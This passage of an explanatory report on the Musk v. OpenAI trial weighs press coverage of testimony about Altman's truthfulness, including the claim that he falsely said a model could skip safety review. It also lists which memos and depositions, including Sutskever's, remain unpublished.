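Harrison Dupré thought Murati's testimony strengthened the case against Altman because a former top executive was now making, under oath, an accusation long discussed in the industry. That is a fair point about Murati's own dealings with Altman. But Harrison Dupré's article emphasized that Altman had falsely claimed legal clearance to skip a safety review, and did not mention that Murati sent the model for review anyway.

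After the verdict, The Philadelphia Inquirer also judged in *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026) that Altman had "hardly emerged unscathed," because several witnesses had questioned his truthfulness. Carl Tobias, a law professor at the University of Richmond, told the newspaper that the "dirty laundry" might damage the reputations of those involved in ways nobody could yet predict. The newspaper's judgment is about how the testimony looked and doesn't depend on whether each accusation was accurate.

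Field focused on Murati's behavior and concluded that her documents "mostly confuse her own story," because she had helped build the case against Altman and then worked for his return. Her change of sides makes it harder to know what she wanted in November 2023, but it is less relevant to whether her complaints were true.

On the day Altman first testified, Axios concluded that the trial had shown how hard it is for any AI leader to "claim the moral high ground." It cited Musk's accusation that Altman had betrayed a charity, Altman's accusation that Musk had wanted to control it, and Altman's investments in companies doing business with OpenAI. These are good reasons to distrust both men's accounts of their own motives, but they provide little evidence about other AI leaders, whose conduct was not on trial.

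Two academics quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer were more concerned about who controls AI than about which man was more honest. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, said the trial showed how much depends on a few powerful people and "their personal rivalries." Dorothy Lund of Columbia Law School pointed out that for-profit corporations run by people like Musk and Altman are developing the technology without a government-led program.

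Journalists also warned readers about Musk's motives. Harrison Dupré noted that Musk runs a competing for-profit AI company and left readers to draw their own conclusions. His rivalry with OpenAI is a good reason to be careful about his own testimony and his lawyers' choice of evidence, but a weaker reason to doubt documents that other people wrote before he sued.

On 11 May, before Sutskever and Altman testified, Bloomberg Law wrote that the trial had produced no "smoking-gun document, text message, or legal contract" and had become a contest over credibility. That reasonably described the dispute over Musk's claim that Altman had promised to keep OpenAI a nonprofit. It was less accurate for the former directors' complaints, because the directors said they had seen screenshots and approval records that could settle some of those complaints.

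### What is still not public

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published the full Sutskever memo. The lawyers at his deposition had a copy marked as an exhibit, and the *New Yorker* reporters saw internal memos, but other people have to rely on the passages they quoted. The most useful unpublished pages may be the texts between Altman and Brockman, because they contain Altman's own words rather than a colleague's description of them. Sutskever's separate memo about Brockman also seems to be unpublished.

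Large parts of the depositions are missing too. The widely shared transcript of Sutskever's deposition covers only about 30 of more than 350 pages. It breaks off as Musk's lawyer Steven Molo starts asking about a sentence in Hagey's article, and resumes more than 30 pages later. Molo complained during the session that Sutskever's lawyer had designated the testimony "highly confidential from the outset," which may explain some of the gaps. The evidence unsealed in early 2026 included excerpts from Toner's and McCauley's depositions, but no former director's or executive's full deposition seems to have been released since.

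Sutskever also said in his deposition that the law firm investigating the ouster had interviewed him. He said he had no reason to doubt the independence of Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, the new directors who oversaw the investigation, but had been too far removed from it to judge its integrity. OpenAI has not released the firm's interviews, which could show whether he, Murati and the former directors gave the same account a few months after the events, before most of the books and articles appeared.
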